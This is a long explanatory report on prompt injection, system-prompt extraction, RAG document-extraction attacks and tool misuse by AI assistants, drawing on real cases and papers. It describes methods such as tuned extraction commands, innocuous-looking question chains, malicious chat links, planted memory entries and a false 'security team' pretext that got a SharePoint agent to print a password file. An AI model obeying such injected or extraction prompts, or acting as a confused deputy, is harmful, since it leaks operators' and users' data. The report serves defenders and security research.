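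Security engineer John Russell reported four issues in Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, including direct and indirect injection that exposed the system prompt, according to TecnetOne, a security vendor. According to HackingPassion, a security blog, he also got around the limits on file uploads by encoding the files as text, and ran commands in Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment for executing code. Microsoft closed the cases, saying they did not qualify as security vulnerabilities, and Russell disagreed.

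According to the same blog, Russell tried the methods on Anthropic's Claude, which refused all of them. This is his best argument, and it counters the claim that language models simply behave this way. It shows that Microsoft could have prevented the behaviour, but not that the behaviour harmed anyone. Running commands in a sandbox would matter a great deal if the sandbox held another customer's files or could reach Microsoft's network. Neither account reports that it did, and neither is a first-hand record of what Russell submitted.

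### What a system prompt is worth

OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search service for doctors, took a very different view of system prompts from Microsoft's. In February 2025, it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in a federal court in Massachusetts. The complaint alleges that Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie repeatedly tried to get the service to reveal its full system prompt, including the worked examples in it. Some of the alleged messages asked for the prompt openly, while others attached the request to an ordinary medical question. OpenEvidence claimed the prompt as a trade secret and, according to the Chambers legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026*, described it as one of its "crown jewels".

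The case ended before a court could decide whether that was right. OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025, after another competitor, Doximity, had bought Pathway. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in its existing case against Doximity. According to the summary in Legal.io's *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, the complaint in that case accused Doximity's engineers of posing as doctors to manipulate the service.

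OpenEvidence later dropped its trade secret claims there too. Bloomberg Law reported that the judge, Richard Stearns, let it proceed with claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, and let Doximity proceed with counterclaims that included defamation and false advertising. On 15 October 2026, OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the court that they had a settlement in principle (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported the settlement five days later. A third suit, against the company behind the Vera Health service, had also been settled, on terms that iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs Vera Health* describes as undisclosed. None of the three suits produced a judgment on whether a system prompt can be a trade secret.

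Whether a system prompt can be a trade secret is unsettled, and the answer depends partly on whether the model can keep it confidential. United States law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. An early Bloomberg Law analysis noted that if a model readily reveals its prompt, the prompt may not be secret. An operator could answer that they told the model to keep it confidential. But HiddenLayer's benchmark showed that models don't reliably follow such instructions, and a court might reasonably ask why the owner relied on that instruction alone.

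Microsoft's and OpenEvidence's positions are compatible. A prompt that took months to refine can be worth money to a competitor, even though reading it doesn't give access to anyone's account. How much it's worth depends on the product. mldangelo notes that Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its consumer apps and xAI publishes those for Grok, so at least two developers see little to lose. The travel assistant's prompt would interest a competitor even less. An employee who extracted it might learn how the operator phrased the restriction and use that to write a better override, but in version A that override would still reach only the handbook.

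### Secrets in the context

Vendors exclude most of these reports because they assume that a user who injects text into his own chat attacks only his own session. Operators can make that assumption false by putting something valuable in the context.

If a developer at the example company pastes the password for the expenses database into the travel assistant's system prompt, an employee who extracts the prompt can open the database with ordinary software. The password serves no purpose in the prompt, because the assistant has no tool that could use it. The chatbot itself changes nothing outside the chat, so any damage comes from what a person does with the extracted text.

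A system prompt can also reveal sensitive facts even if it contains no passwords. If the operator adds an instruction never to discuss the closure of the Lyon office, an employee who reads the prompt learns that someone is considering a closure. Adding this rule is riskier than leaving the closure out of the prompt, because the model couldn't have disclosed the plan before the operator mentioned it.

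Google's 2023 condition covers this situation. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still contained a version of it in March 2025, under which prompt extraction counts if the prompt holds sensitive information. Microsoft's blanket exclusion leads to the same practical advice, because if extraction is not a vulnerability, the operator has to write every system prompt on the assumption that users will read it.

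The same applies to the rest of the context. A bug that mixed two employees' conversations, or a memory feature shared between them, could let one employee extract the other's questions, which is why Microsoft grades the extraction of other users' inputs separately. Retrieval from a private document store exposes more text, since the search adds new text to the context for every question.

### Output that runs in someone else's browser

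The bound applies only when the answer is handled as text. If the chat window inserts the model's output directly into the page, and the output contains a script, the browser runs the script. Security engineers call this cross-site scripting, or XSS. When the script runs only in the browser of the person who caused it, they call it self-XSS and rarely worry about it, because that person could have run the same code on their own computer. Donald demonstrated self-XSS at Eurostar.

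The problem becomes serious when somebody else opens the conversation. According to mldangelo, this usually happens when a support agent reads the transcript, users share a chat, or the server stores the output and displays it in another person's session. Eurostar's weak checks on conversation identifiers might have allowed the last of these, but Donald didn't test the full attack chain.

In 2025, researchers found a more damaging case in Lena, Lenovo's customer service chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that a combination of prompt injection and XSS allowed the theft of session cookies and potentially gave access to corporate systems. A website uses a session cookie to recognise a browser that has already logged in, so a thief who copies the cookie may be able to act as that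 user without a password. Lenovo has since patched the flaw. The OECD labels its summary as AI-generated, but Willing also mentions the leaked cookies.

The attacker's gain here came from a fault in how the website displayed the model's output, and the model needed no tools. In version A, an employee could try the same thing if the finance department reviews chat logs on an internal web page. He would ask the model for output containing a script and wait for a colleague with wider access to open the log. Whether or not the model follows the travel rule, the operator can stop this completely by displaying the answers as plain text, or by removing scripts and other active code before the page shows them.

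Some chatbots also send their output to other people. Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti earned over 50,000 dollars in rewards by testing customer service bots over a few weekends. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) summarises his clearest finding, which used a common feature that emails customers a transcript of their chat. De Ceukelaire forged the sender's address on an email to make his request appear to come from a real customer. He then typed a simple instruction that made the bot write a phishing message, which went out from the company's own support address. The ability to send email takes this bot past the limits of version A, though its operator might still think of it as a plain question-and-answer bot with one added convenience.

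### Links that fill the victim's chat box

A chat service may also let a web address include a question, so that clicking the link opens the chat and submits the question. An outsider can then write a message, put it in a link, and have the service receive it as the victim's own when the victim clicks.

The security company Varonis demonstrated this against Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers, in an attack called Reprompt. As Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains, the attacker hides a prompt in a parameter of an otherwise legitimate Copilot link. A single click on the link runs the prompt in the victim's existing session. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the attacker's server then supplies further instructions, so nobody can tell from the link alone what data will be taken. The Alliance's examples include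 a summary of the files the victim opened that day and where the victim lives. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026, and Malwarebytes found no evidence that criminals had used it.

Varonis found another route in the same year, which it named CoSnitch. The researchers kept asking Copilot questions about itself until they had learned enough from its answers to attack it. The attack combined three flaws, used malicious links, and planted false entries in the assistant's persistent memory. Microsoft patched the vulnerability and rated its severity 8.8 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) lists both Copilot Personal and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, among the affected products.

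These attacks combine features of direct and indirect injection. A third party writes the text, as in indirect injection, but the model receives it as a user message. The instruction hierarchy offers little protection, because users are entitled to ask about their own files and the request needn't conflict with any operator rule. The operator has to change how the link works, for example by having it fill the box and wait for the user to press Enter, and must also restrict where the answer can be sent.

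How much an attacker can steal still depends on what the assistant can access. Copilot had access to personal data in the victim's account, whereas a link to version A would bring up the travel handbook on the victim's screen, where the attacker wouldn't see it. The attacker might get the assistant to display a false expenses rule or a link to a fake login page, and a colleague could believe it because it appeared in the company's own tool. The gain is modest, but it affects someone other than the person who wrote the prompt.

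Reprompt, the flaw Varonis found, also helps explain why Microsoft rejected Russell's reports, which it did in the same month that it fixed Reprompt. Both involved prompt injection into Copilot, but the accounts of Russell's reports describe no victim, while Reprompt let an outsider take another user's data after a single click.

### Failed attempts

Case reports can't provide an attack success rate because they rarely include failed attempts. The Chevrolet case is a partial exception. Horwitz said the logs showed visitors trying for hours, with far more failures than successes. Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the bot often refused and kept to the subject of cars, but nobody published a count. Ten screenshots of a misbehaving bot could come from 20 attempts or from 20,000, a success rate per attempt of 50% or 0.05%.

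The published successes aren't a random sample either. People share the funny ones, and security companies choose findings that advertise their services. An employee who quietly obtains a confidential memo has good reason not to post it, and his employer may never notice. Honest reports also go missing. After Eurostar lost track of Donald's report, he wondered how many others had disappeared when the company changed its reporting system.

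## Laboratory experiments: pulling unrelated documents through the chat

In a laboratory, researchers can count failed attempts as well as successes, which wasn't possible with the case reports. They fill a document store themselves, send the chatbot a fixed number of messages, and check which passages come back. Their test systems resemble version B. The answer still can't reveal more about a document than the context does, but the user's message now affects what the context contains.

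### How the message steers the search

In version B, the employee's message is both the search query and the request to the model. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) divides a hostile message into an "information" part, which steers the search, and a "command" part, which instructs the model, usually to repeat the results word for word.

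The search scores each passage by sim(m, p), the cosine described earlier, where m is the message's embedding and p is the passage's. It keeps the k highest-scoring passages even when every score is low, unless the operator has set a minimum score.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for travel, staffing and rules. (Real embeddings have hundreds, and the individual numbers don't have such clear meanings.) The taxi passage is (1, 0, 0), a passage from the restructuring memo is (0, 1, 0), and a handbook note that this edition replaces all earlier instructions is (0.6, 0, 0.8). An employee types only an override, which tells the assistant that its instructions no longer apply and has an embedding of roughly (0, 0, 1). The note scores 0.8 and the other two passages score 0. The memo passage is therefore not retrieved, so the model can't show it to the employee even if the override makes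 the model ignore every rule.

If he also asks for the restructuring plans, his message moves to about (0, 0.8, 0.6). The memo passage scores 0.8 and the note 0.48, so the memo comes first. A plain question about restructuring, with no override, would be close to (0, 1, 0) and give the memo a score of 1. The override therefore makes the search slightly worse. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) warns about this effect with long jailbreak templates, which can pull the search away from the documents the attacker wants.

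The retrieved passages also affect whether the model follows the command. In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) appended a fixed text to other people's questions to make the model give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. The chosen answer appeared in 45.8% of responses on average with the added text alone, and in 98.1% when they had also planted supporting passages in the store. According to the paper, a model given ordinary passages often ignores the injected instruction. Unlike an employee typing in a chat window, this attacker can write to the store, and the goal is a false answer rather than a confidential document. Still, the experiment suggests that an override is less likely to work when the search returns nothing related to it.

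### From one memo to the whole store

In version B, the employee's first question about restructuring may fetch five of the memo's 40 passages. At that rate, reading all 40 takes at least eight questions, and probably more, because some passages will come back repeatedly. If each question returns k of N passages at random, one question misses a given passage with probability 1 − k/N, and q independent questions all miss it with probability (1 − k/N)^q. The expected share seen after q questions is therefore 1 − (1 − k/N)^q. If his questions draw only on the memo, N is 40, and he can expect to have seen 66% of it after eight questions and 93% after 20.

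Copying the whole store is slower. With N = 1,000 and k = 5, the formula gives 39% of the passages copied after 100 questions and 78% after 300. Reaching 95% takes about 600 questions, although 200 would cover everything if no passage came back twice.

A real search returns passages related to the question's subject rather than a random sample, which makes it easier to extract one particular memo but harder to extract the whole collection. Some passages are close to many questions and keep coming back, while others are rarely among the nearest five. Even when the search finds a passage, the model may refuse to reproduce it or may only summarise it.

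Experiments by He and colleagues show how far this lowers the total. They built stores of 1,000 documents and retrieved ten per question, so the formula predicts that an attacker would recover 63% of the documents after 100 questions and 95% after 300. In one test, they paired a command that GPT-4o mini nearly always obeyed with random pieces of text from outside the store. They recovered only 20.8% after 100 questions and 32.5% after 300, evidently because random text doesn't retrieve documents at random. The formula therefore greatly overestimates how much an attacker would recover without a better way of searching.

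### The first attacks, in 2024

The earliest of these attacks on RAG systems were simple. Zhenting Qi and colleagues, and separately Shenglai Zeng and colleagues, combined a plain request to repeat the context with randomly chosen text to steer the search. Qi's group also got text out of 25 customised versions of ChatGPT that people had published, using no more than two messages for each, according to He and colleagues. In another study that He and colleagues cite, 618 of 1,331 such chatbots leaked files, 3,645 in all, including a bank's internal audit records. These were live products, so the problem isn't confined to the laboratory. But their builders had uploaded files to chatbots that strangers could use, which is more careless than keeping an assistant behind a company login.

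Later attacks in the same year used each answer to choose the next message. RAG-Thief, by Jiang and colleagues, starts from a recovered passage and writes text that might come before or after it. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) explains that the attack relies on such text being likely to retrieve the neighbouring passages. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) automated the process with a freely available language model and embedding model, aiming to extract as much of the hidden store as possible.

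Cohen and colleagues took the opposite approach to RAG-Thief. Their attack, DGEA, composes each message so that its embedding is far from those of everything recovered so far, and adds a role-play jailbreak to make the model repeat the retrieved passages. The messages often look like gibberish because the attack picks words for their effect on the embedding. In another paper, He and colleagues argue that this strategy tends to fail when the attacker doesn't know the target's embedding model. Embeddings have so many dimensions that a point far from the known documents is usually far from all the others too, so the search keeps returning the same few passages.

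### SECRET: a tailored command and a better search

He and colleagues built their own attack, SECRET, to improve both halves of the message. In the first phase, one language model proposes wordings of the command, the target responds, and another model scores how faithfully the response seems to repeat documents. The best wordings guide the next round of proposals. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, this phase took fewer than 16 messages to the target on average. The attacker then keeps the wording fixed and varies only the text that steers the search.

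The second phase alternates between two ways of searching. The attacker first sends pieces of unrelated public text until one retrieves a new document. A small language model then blends that document with details from another text, and the attacker uses the result to search for neighbouring documents. When this stops finding new documents, the attacker returns to public text to look for another part of the store.

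The researchers tested SECRET and older attacks on four models, using one store of medical conversations and another of emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They counted a document as recovered only if the output differed from it by at most 10% on a standard measure of edits. The table shows the percentage of the medical store recovered after 300 messages. The first figure in each cell is for a system with no special protection, and the second is for one whose system prompt told the model not to disclose text from the store.

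| Attack | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhenting Qi and colleagues | 11.1 / 0.0 | 5.5 / 0.0 | 18.2 / 0.0 | 19.3 / 17.8 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 7.6 / 0.0 | 23.5 / 1.0 | 23.1 / 0.0 | 23.6 / 8.0 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.0 / 0.0 | 15.2 / 16.4 | 14.7 / 0.0 | 16.1 / 8.2 |
| RAG-Thief | 0.0 / 0.0 | 25.0 / 0.0 | 39.2 / 0.0 | 44.7 / 0.0 |
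| SECRET | 36.5 / 34.0 | 49.1 / 48.1 | 48.3 / 45.7 | 48.7 / 49.4 |

The extra instruction stopped most of the older attacks on the three commercial models, but it barely affected SECRET. The figures with this instruction are more realistic for an internal assistant, since most operators will have written something similar. He et al. write that even the unprotected Claude refused nearly all of the older attacks, but the refusal rates they report are between 0% and 45%. In most cases, something other than refusal must therefore explain Claude's low figures, such as Claude summarising text that the attacker wanted copied.

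One test added the parts of SECRET one at a time to measure how much each half of the message contributes. When asked plainly to repeat its context, GPT-4o mini refused every time, so the attacker recovered nothing. The tailored command alone raised recovery to 32.5% after 300 messages, and adding the better search raised it to 54.2%. The command's wording mattered more in this test, but only because the model refused every plain request. Against a model that repeats its context on request, any gain would have to come from the search.

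In a further test relevant to the shared index in version B, He and colleagues varied the number of documents retrieved per question from 5 to 20. Each time, they sent just enough messages to cover the whole store if no document came up twice, and they recovered about 30% of it. Retrieving fewer documents per question therefore slows an attacker down but doesn't prevent the attack.

They also mixed Wikipedia text into the medical store and counted only the medical documents recovered. In the longer runs, the share recovered fell from 44.2%, with one Wikipedia document for every five medical ones, to 33.5% with equal numbers. Once the attacker had recovered one medical document, they could use it to find neighbouring ones. The restructuring memo would be exposed in the same way, since the 960 passages on other subjects would do little to hide it from someone who had already found one piece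 of it.

A strict standard for recovery can also make a protection look better than it is. In one experiment, another model summarised the retrieved documents before the chatbot received them, and the share counted as recovered fell to zero. But the extracted summaries were still very close in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.911, and a summary can be enough for an employee who wants to know whether his office is closing.

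### Questions that look ordinary

SECRET and the older attacks all contain a command to copy text, which a filter can look for. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack without this command, called IKEA (Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack). The attacker asks only questions that a normal user might ask, such as how doctors diagnose genetic disorders, then saves the answers and gradually assembles a copy of the store's contents.

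The attacker's program starts with the store's general subject, which the researchers assume is public. It uses a language model to list related words and write a question about one of them. If the assistant replies that it doesn't know, the program becomes less likely to choose similar words again. If the answer is useful, the program looks for related material. Let m be the embedding of the question, y that of the answer, and w that of a possible new word. The program considers only words for which sim(w, y) ≥ 0.5·sim(m, y), which keeps it close to material the store is known to contain. It then chooses the one least similar to the question it just asked. When the questions or answers begin to repeat, the program starts again elsewhere.

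Wang, Qu and colleagues sent 256 questions to each of five stores: medical conversations, material on Harry Potter, Pokémon descriptions, legal contracts and a large general collection. They measured efficiency as the number of different passages retrieved for questions the assistant answered, divided by the maximum number of passages all the searches could have returned. A score of 1 means every search returned only new passages and the assistant never refused.

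With Llama-3.1-8B as the model and no defences, IKEA scored between 0.58 and 0.87. The best of three older attacks scored between 0.13 and 0.41, depending on the store. *Pirates of the RAG* received an answer to nearly every message on four of the five stores but scored at most 0.19, because it kept retrieving the same passages. When the researchers added three defences to the input (a check on the user's intention, a keyword filter and a protective instruction), all three older attacks scored zero, while IKEA still scored between 0.56 and 0.88.

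Wang, Qu and colleagues write that IKEA extracts "over 91% of text chunks", but this figure matches one of their efficiency scores for the medical store and is not the share of the store extracted. If the assistant keeps four passages per question, as in their follow-up tests, 256 questions retrieve 1,024 passages, including repeats, and a score of 0.87 means about 890 different ones. That is less than 1% of the medical dataset's 112,000 rows. The Pokémon dataset has only 1,270 rows, so a score of 0.61 there means about half of it was extracted. For comparison, the random-draw formula gives 55% of a store that size, or an efficiency of 0.69.

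The score also counts a passage whenever the search retrieves it and the assistant answers, even if the answer uses none of it. To check how much of the text reached the attacker, the researchers compared the answers with the retrieved passages. On the medical store, the average overlap in wording with the closest passage was 0.28 and the similarity in meaning was 0.71. When the model answered the same questions without the store, the similarity in meaning was 0.58, so some of the apparent leak was general medical knowledge the model already had.

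A further test used news articles published after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them. The similarity was 0.70, which is better evidence that ordinary questions can extract text the model didn't already know. The researchers also built a substitute assistant from the medical answers and had it diagnose conditions from descriptions of symptoms. It was right 38% of the time, compared with 41% using the original store and between 5% and 17% using text from the older attacks, so the method would be useful to a competitor who wanted to copy a medical service.

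Such questions are hard to detect because each one is legitimate on its own. One detector analyzed the sequence of questions and another measured drift in their meaning. At settings where each wrongly flagged 10% of normal users, the first caught 24% of the IKEA runs, while the second caught 11%, barely better than guessing. The same detectors caught nearly all of the RAG-Thief and DGEA runs.

Most of these questions fall outside the definition of direct injection, because the user doesn't ask the model to break a rule. In version B, however, a question about restructuring conflicts with the travel rule. An employee could instead ask who pays the travel costs of staff whose office is closing. The search might return passages from the memo, and the model might use them in an answer about expenses. Wang, Qu and colleagues didn't test a rule of this kind, so their scores don't show how often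 such a question would work.

### Six attacks under the same conditions

The experiments so far used different document stores, models and measures, and the researchers usually found their own attack the best. Qi, Sahu and colleagues ran six attacks under the same conditions on four datasets, including the Enron emails. They measured retrieval separately from the model's output, as the share of retrieved passages that were new.

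Their ranking for retrieval without defences reverses the one in *Silent Leaks*. DGEA scored 60.9% and IKEA 24.5%. Even messages aimed at random points among the embeddings of Wikipedia sentences scored 56.9%. When the search discarded passages below a minimum similarity, DGEA fell to 24.0% and IKEA rose to 31.3%. IKEA's score could rise without IKEA finding more text, because the search returned fewer passages in total and the new ones could make up a larger share.

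Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the attacker knows. DGEA did well when the attacker used the same embedding model as the target, but its score dropped sharply otherwise, whereas IKEA's stayed about the same. In *Silent Leaks*, too, DGEA's efficiency on the medical store fell from 0.41 to 0.15 when the target changed its embedding model. IKEA was ahead in both of those cases, however, so the attacker's knowledge doesn't explain the whole disagreement. The two groups also used different language models and numbers of passages per question. Neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing a defence, because it may not hold for an operator's own system.

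A simple request to repeat the context generally worked. Surprisingly, adding the classic instruction to ignore all previous instructions gave the lowest attack success rate of the four wordings tested, measured as the share of messages that got an informative answer based on the target documents. Qi, Sahu and colleagues think the familiar phrase often triggers the model's safety training. Detailed instructions for copying the text worked best, ahead of role-play jailbreaks. The commercial models also copied more faithfully than the open ones, which the researchers attribute to their following instructions better. An employee who uses the best-known prompt injection phrase may therefore do worse than one who simply asks for the source text.

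The way the operator stores documents also affected how much attackers could extract. They got the least from documents split into fixed-length passages, because the splits broke up the text and the overlaps between passages repeated it. They got much more private information per word from stores of short factual statements, such as who is related to whom.

Researchers continue to improve how attackers search the store. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates which topics a store contains, uses the estimate to write the next messages, and reports substantially better extraction than earlier methods. *SNAPRAG* (2026) describes slightly altering passages the attacker has already recovered until their embeddings differ enough from those seen before. The attacker does this with an embedding model on their own computer and needs no access to the target's. Neither method changes what the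 assistant's search is allowed to return.

### Whether existing controls stop single messages

Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, consider direct attacks "mostly thwarted by existing controls" because a single suspicious message is easy to catch. In their example, an employee tells the assistant to ignore company policy and asks about a confidential merger. The controls they have in mind are a system prompt that forbids disclosure, a content filter and a classifier trained to recognise injections. Their description of the problem assumes that these controls stop most direct attacks, and they offer no measurements to support this.

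Other studies support the narrower claim that defenses can stop simpler attacks. In tests by He and colleagues, one defensive sentence stopped most of the older attacks on the commercial models. Qi, Sahu and colleagues found that a language model used as a filter caught most messages containing an explicit command. A crude demand for the merger document would probably fail too.

But every SECRET message is self-contained, and the attack recovered between 34.0% and 49.4% of the medical store despite the defensive sentence. Two off-the-shelf detectors flagged none of the messages or the answers to them. A third, built for prompt injection, recognised the commands tailored to two of the models but missed those for the other two. It also flagged 96.1% of a set of complicated but harmless prompts, so few operators could leave it on. The assumption is therefore too broad for 2025, at least against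 someone who spends time on the wording.

It may be closer to the truth now. SECRET's targets were models from 2024 and early 2025, and the best models in HiddenLayer's 2026 benchmark followed over 95% of rules on disclosure. But those tests used fixed messages, while SECRET keeps rewriting its command until the target complies. A fair comparison would require running SECRET against the newer models.

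Balashov and colleagues are more concerned about a series of harmless-looking questions whose answers each reveal a little. They estimate that if a secret has H bits of uncertainty and each answer reveals b bits on average, the attacker needs about H/b questions. Suppose the memo names one of eight offices for closure, all equally likely as far as the employee knows. The uncertainty is log2(8) = 3 bits, and a truthful yes or no reveals at most one, so three well-chosen questions are enough, and the model never has to quote the memo. In the researchers' simulated company, an attacker reconstructed a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy over 20 turns.

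This attack still depends on the search finding the relevant passages of the memo. Balashov and colleagues write that the search should ideally return only documents the user may read, but their insider obtains one he isn't authorised to see. If he types the questions himself, this can happen only when the permission check is missing or broken.

### A store without permissions

Most of the other experiments have no permission check. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) defines a leak in terms of a sensitive subset of the documents, and Qi, Sahu and colleagues' formula also allows for a chosen target within the store, but the experiments usually count every document as a target. This makes sense if the attacker is an outsider copying a commercial database. For an internal assistant, the sensitive subset differs between employees, and most of the store may be open to everyone. If an employee used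 SECRET to copy half of the travel handbook, the recovery rate would be 50%, even though he could have downloaded the whole handbook from the company intranet.

The figures can also understate the danger. The experiments mostly measure how much of a whole document store an attacker can extract, which takes hundreds of messages, while the employee in version B wants one memo of forty passages and can name its subject. None of the main results measures how many questions it takes to get a single known document, or how often a rule limiting the assistant to travel interferes. The test that mixed medical documents with Wikipedia text comes closest, but its attacker was still trying to collect everything he could.

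An employee also has less freedom than these attackers because he sends his messages from an account in his own name. Three hundred requests for the assistant's source text would stand out in the logs if anyone read them, though twenty ordinary questions might not.

The experiments show what can happen when the search is allowed to return any passage to any user. With correct permission filtering, SECRET could still return a large part of the documents the employee is already allowed to open, but none of the memo.

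## Penetration tests: what changes when the assistant has tools

Every laboratory attack on a document store produced only text on the attacker's screen. An assistant with tools can also change records, send messages and run programs. Most of the evidence about such assistants comes from penetration tests, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission or one they built for the purpose.

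### How a tool call works

A language model only produces text, so it can't open a database by itself. The operator's program describes each available tool in the context, including its name, purpose and required inputs. In version C, one tool looks up a staff record by name. When a record would help with an answer, the model writes the tool's name and the colleague's name in a format the program recognises. The program then pauses the model, runs the lookup and adds the result to the context. The model continues from there, either calling another tool or answering.

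In one early system, little separated a tool call from ordinary text. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) examines chatbots built with Langchain, a software library that connects models to databases. Langchain gave the model a form with fields for the question, a database command, the result and the answer. Without intervention, the model would have filled in every field and invented the result. Langchain therefore stopped the model at the result field, ran the command it had written, inserted the real result, and had it continue.

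Tools loosen the limits that protected version A, because the model's tool calls bring new material into the context. A change to a record also takes effect as soon as the program runs the call, before the model has written its answer, so a filter on the answer cannot prevent it.

The program has to run each call under some identity, and the database usually checks only that identity. If the program uses the employee's own account, the database will block access to a colleague's record, however persuasive the prompt is. If it uses a service account, every request arrives under the same trusted login, whoever is typing. Some internal services require no login and accept any request from the right machine.

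Let U be the set of actions the employee may take himself, S the set the assistant's account permits, and T the set its tools can carry out. If he can get the model to write any tool call he likes, he gains (S ∩ T) ∖ U, the actions the assistant can take and he can't. In version A, T is empty, so he gains nothing. He also gains nothing if the assistant acts under his own account, because then S = U. With a broad service account and several tools, he can gain many actions.

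### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than its user and is led by the user to exercise that authority on the user's behalf. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper. *The Confused Deputy* tells what Hardy called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and Tymshare's billing file. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing data.

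The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. Hardy explained that the compiler ran with authority "stemming from two sources", the customer and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using.

Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) reject each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to write there. It could refuse to write to its own directory, but a customer might legitimately need that too. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but there may be other sensitive files, and access control isn't a compiler's job. An operator who lists forbidden requests in a system prompt is attempting the same kind of repair, which is weaker still because the model may not follow the list.

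In version C, the assistant is the deputy, and a user can exercise its authority by typing one sentence. Suppose its service account can read and edit every staff record, while an employee can see only his own.

- He asks for a colleague's home address so that he can send her flowers. The model writes a lookup with her name, and the program runs it. Her whole record enters the context, including her salary and bank account, even if the answer mentions only the address.
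- He writes that he is the colleague and has changed banks. The model writes an edit with her name and his account number, and her next salary goes to him.
- He asks the assistant to tell the sales team that the expenses site has moved, and supplies a link. The model writes an email, and the team receives it from an address they trust.

None of these requests is about travel expenses, so a model that follows the system prompt should refuse all three. Many will, but in HiddenLayer's benchmark, models were much worse at following rules about tools than rules about topics.

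### A password file in SharePoint

Pen Test Partners, the company behind the Eurostar findings, has used Microsoft's Copilot in red team exercises, in which testers imitate an intruder inside a client's network. SharePoint sites can have an AI agent that answers questions about the files stored there. *Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint* (Barradell-Johns, 2025) reports that the testers used such agents to find passwords, internal server names, and old security reports that might point to flaws nobody had fixed.

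The agents sometimes refused when a request looked malicious. The testers had more success when they appeared to be protecting the organisation. In one message, the tester claimed to belong to the security team, said he had been removing secrets from the site, and asked which files might still contain any.

On one engagement, the testers found a text file with a name like "Passwords.txt" next to an encrypted spreadsheet of extremely sensitive information. Their account had Restricted View permission, which lets a user read a document in the browser but not download it, but SharePoint would not open this file even in the browser. When the testers asked the agent for the file's contents, it printed them, and they used the passwords to open the spreadsheet.

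Reading the file through the agent also kept the testers off its "accessed by" list, where other users might have noticed them. Barradell-Johns confirmed this in a test environment, where a file opened directly showed a recent view but one read through the agent did not. An administrator could still have detected the access, because Microsoft's monitoring tools record who uses the agents and which files the agents read. In his experience, though, even mature organisations monitored little beyond billing.

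The false story about a clean-up included a claim of authority, but it targeted the model's general caution rather than any rule the client is known to have written, so it resembles a jailbreak. For the password file, Barradell-Johns describes no trick. The account was formally entitled to read the file, so (S ∩ T) ∖ U was empty. The restriction that failed was on how the user could open the file, and it evidently applied to the browser but not to the agent. An operator who compares only permissions would miss this kind of gap.

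Tony Redmond, who writes about administering Microsoft 365, criticized the test within days. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online*, he pointed out that Copilot always works as the signed-in user and can't find anything that user can't access. After the press picked up the story, he expanded on his objections in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Why Copilot Access to “Restricted” Passwords Isn’t as Big an Issue*. He argued that the test assumes that the attacker already controls an employee's account, that the company manages access to its files badly, and that it has not deployed the tools that would keep sensitive files away from Copilot.

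Redmond conceded that Copilot finds information faster than older methods and leaves no trace in the list of recently accessed files. He thought the agent had read the encrypted spreadsheet, and showed that Copilot can display passwords from a password-protected Excel sheet. But the testers described a text file beside the spreadsheet, so weak Excel protection doesn't explain how the agent read it.

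His point about a compromised account matters a great deal if the attacker is an outsider, who has to break in before asking Copilot anything. An employee who attacks his own company's assistant already has an account and a licence. The complaint about administration holds in both cases, because somebody had left passwords in a text file on a shared site.

Companies that do deploy the available controls can't rely on them completely. Fox News reported that from 21 January 2026, a bug let Copilot summarise emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts despite confidentiality labels and policies meant to prevent this. The bug showed that Copilot could ignore a correctly configured label, though by Microsoft's account the affected emails were ones the user had written, so it didn't open a colleague's mailbox.

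### A travel agent with other people's cards

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an assistant much closer to version C. Tenable's researchers built a travel agent in Copilot Studio, which lets employees create AI agents without writing code. Customers could book a trip, look up a reservation and change it. The agent kept the reservations in a SharePoint file, which the researchers had filled with invented names and card details. They also gave the agent restrictive instructions, which, according to Ynet's *Free flights, leaking credit card data*, strictly required it to verify a customer's identity before disclosing or changing anything.

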